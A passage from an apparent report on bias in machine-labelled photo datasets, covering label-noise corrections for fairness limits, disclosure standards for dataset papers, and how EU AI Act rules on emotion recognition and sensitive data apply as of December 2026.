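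The drawback of reweighting is that the model relies more heavily on fewer images. If the VLM has mislabelled some men as angry women, their images also count 1.78 times. In the earlier experiments, balancing removed at most 28% of SigLIP's largest gender gap and made CLIP worse at matching images with captions.

Other methods change the fairness target instead of the data. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) uses the wrong group labels to work out alternative limits that the system must meet in training to be fair to the true groups. It also notes that wrong group labels mainly affect fairness, while wrong outcome labels mainly affect accuracy. That distinction is less useful for emotion labels, because errors that are more common for women than for men affect both fairness and accuracy.

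Suppose a system decides who gets an instant refund, and 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women qualify. The system decides every case correctly, so its approval rates for men and women differ by 20 points. The developer wants a gap of at most 10 points, but a random 20% of its gender labels are swapped, which shrinks every measured gap to 60% of its true size.

| Limit on the measured gap | True gap | Accuracy |
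|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 100% |
| 10 points (ignores the labelling errors) | about 17 points | about 98% |
| 6 points (allows for them) | 10 points | 95% |

To meet the stricter limit, the system has to make ten wrong decisions, such as approving five women who don't qualify and rejecting five men who do. Whether that is worthwhile depends on why fewer women qualify. If the refund rules are unfair, some of the decisions counted as wrong may be better than the ones the rules require.

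The developer also needs to know the error rate of the group labels. If the true rate is 30% instead of 20%, a limit of 6 points on the measured gap allows a true gap of 15. The benefit reported in *FairSplit* disappeared when 30% of the group labels were wrong, which suggests that a method that doesn't allow for these errors can fail completely. Checking a few hundred labels first is therefore likely to help more than choosing a more sophisticated training method.

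### What a dataset paper should disclose

Most of the open questions about PicPersona-TOD concern facts that its authors had or could have collected cheaply. A paper about a dataset with machine labels should report:

- the full prompt for each attribute, the permitted answers and how the images were cropped
- the exact model version, the date, and whether the labels are the likeliest answers or random samples
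- the number of refusals, unusable replies and "unclear" answers, and what happened to those photographs
- error rates for each group on a random sample with human or self-reported labels, including who the labellers were
- the number of people with each combination of emotion, gender and age, before and after every filter
- the population with which the authors compare the dataset

The count of missing answers would explain why 16.47% of PicPersona-TOD has no reported gender. The training experiments showed that combinations of emotion and gender matter most for predicting unfairness, and a table of three emotions by two genders needs only six numbers.

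Human labels for 500 photographs would cost about $40 per attribute, at 8 cents per label. A sample of that size is enough to expose large errors, but not to measure a group that makes up 1% of the data.

FHIBE comes close to this standard. Its public datasheet, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), explains the dataset's purpose by answering standard questions. The dataset also links each annotation to an anonymous annotator and gives the annotator's age, pronouns and ancestry if they chose to share them. Sony publishes data on disability and pregnancy only as totals, because detailed tables can expose individuals. Other dataset creators may need to merge very small groups for the same reason.

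### European Union rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them in July 2026. The rules that matter most for labelling photographs of people are:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
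| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring race, religion and some other traits from biometric data | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Since summer 2026 |
| Data-governance duties for listed high-risk uses, including emotion recognition | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

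#### Banned inferences and the exception for datasets

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces both bans. The first covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop could not use such a system to monitor whether its staff look cheerful, but this ban would not stop it from using one on customers.

The second ban covers systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as facial features, to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Age and gender are not among these traits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only if several conditions are all met, including that the system categorises individuals and infers a sensitive trait.

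This ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. Recital 30, part of the Act's explanatory text, gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. The exception probably also allows an auditor to label perceived race in a dataset to look for bias, since the ban doesn't cover inferring hair colour and an exception limited to traits like that would hardly be needed.

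The exception's limits are less certain. The Act exempts any labelling or filtering of such datasets, but according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, the European Commission's guidelines allow it only when strictly necessary. Those guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices*. A developer who collected the photographs in breach of data-protection law can't rely on the exception, and it doesn't apply to the ban on inferring emotions.

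#### Sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of sensitive data, such as racial or ethnic origin and health. This makes auditing harder, because auditors need to know people's race to check whether a system treats racial groups equally. The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias. Article 4a, added by the Digital Omnibus, extends this permission to the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but doesn't require them to look for bias.

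Developers may use sensitive data to correct bias only if they show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data, limit who can see it, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. They may not pass it on to anyone else. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection authorities had asked for such limits in January 2026.

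Article 4a therefore suits a private audit better than a public dataset. A company could label the race of people in its own photographs, measure its system's errors and then delete the labels, but it could not use this permission to publish the labels. Explicit consent, like that obtained by Sony for FHIBE, is a safer basis for a public dataset.

#### Which labelling systems count as high-risk

The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Annex III*, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive attributes the system infers. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives inferring ethnic origin and judging a caller's mood from their voice in a call centre as examples of high-risk uses. According to the same page, estimating age and inferring a customer's gender to personalise a service are not high-risk under this heading, because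 neither attribute is sensitive under the GDPR.

The Commission doesn't count observing that someone is smiling as emotion recognition, so the label "smiling" may fall outside the rules when "happy" falls within them. The distinction also makes sense as measurement, since a photograph shows a smile more reliably than a feeling. But renaming the label probably wouldn't exempt a system that still used the smile to infer the user's mood. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that such guidance isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

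A shopping assistant that adapts to a customer's apparent mood could therefore be high-risk, while one that adapts only to apparent age and gender probably isn't.

#### The postponed duties on training data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act contains the duties most relevant to skewed datasets. Developers of high-risk systems must manage how they collect and label data, state their assumptions about what the data measure, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will be used on, and as free of errors as possible. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text.

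A developer who treats GPT-4o's "happy" labels as a measure of happiness would have to state that assumption and probably defend it. An overall accuracy figure would be weak evidence that the data are representative if the VLM missed most older people. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or require equal numbers of women and men, so developers and regulators will have to judge what is enough for each use.

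These duties do not apply to emotion recognition until 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act separately exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though data-protection law still applies to them. A university could train a model like Pictor for an experiment without meeting the Act's requirements, but a company that installed it in a shop's kiosks could not rely on that exemption.
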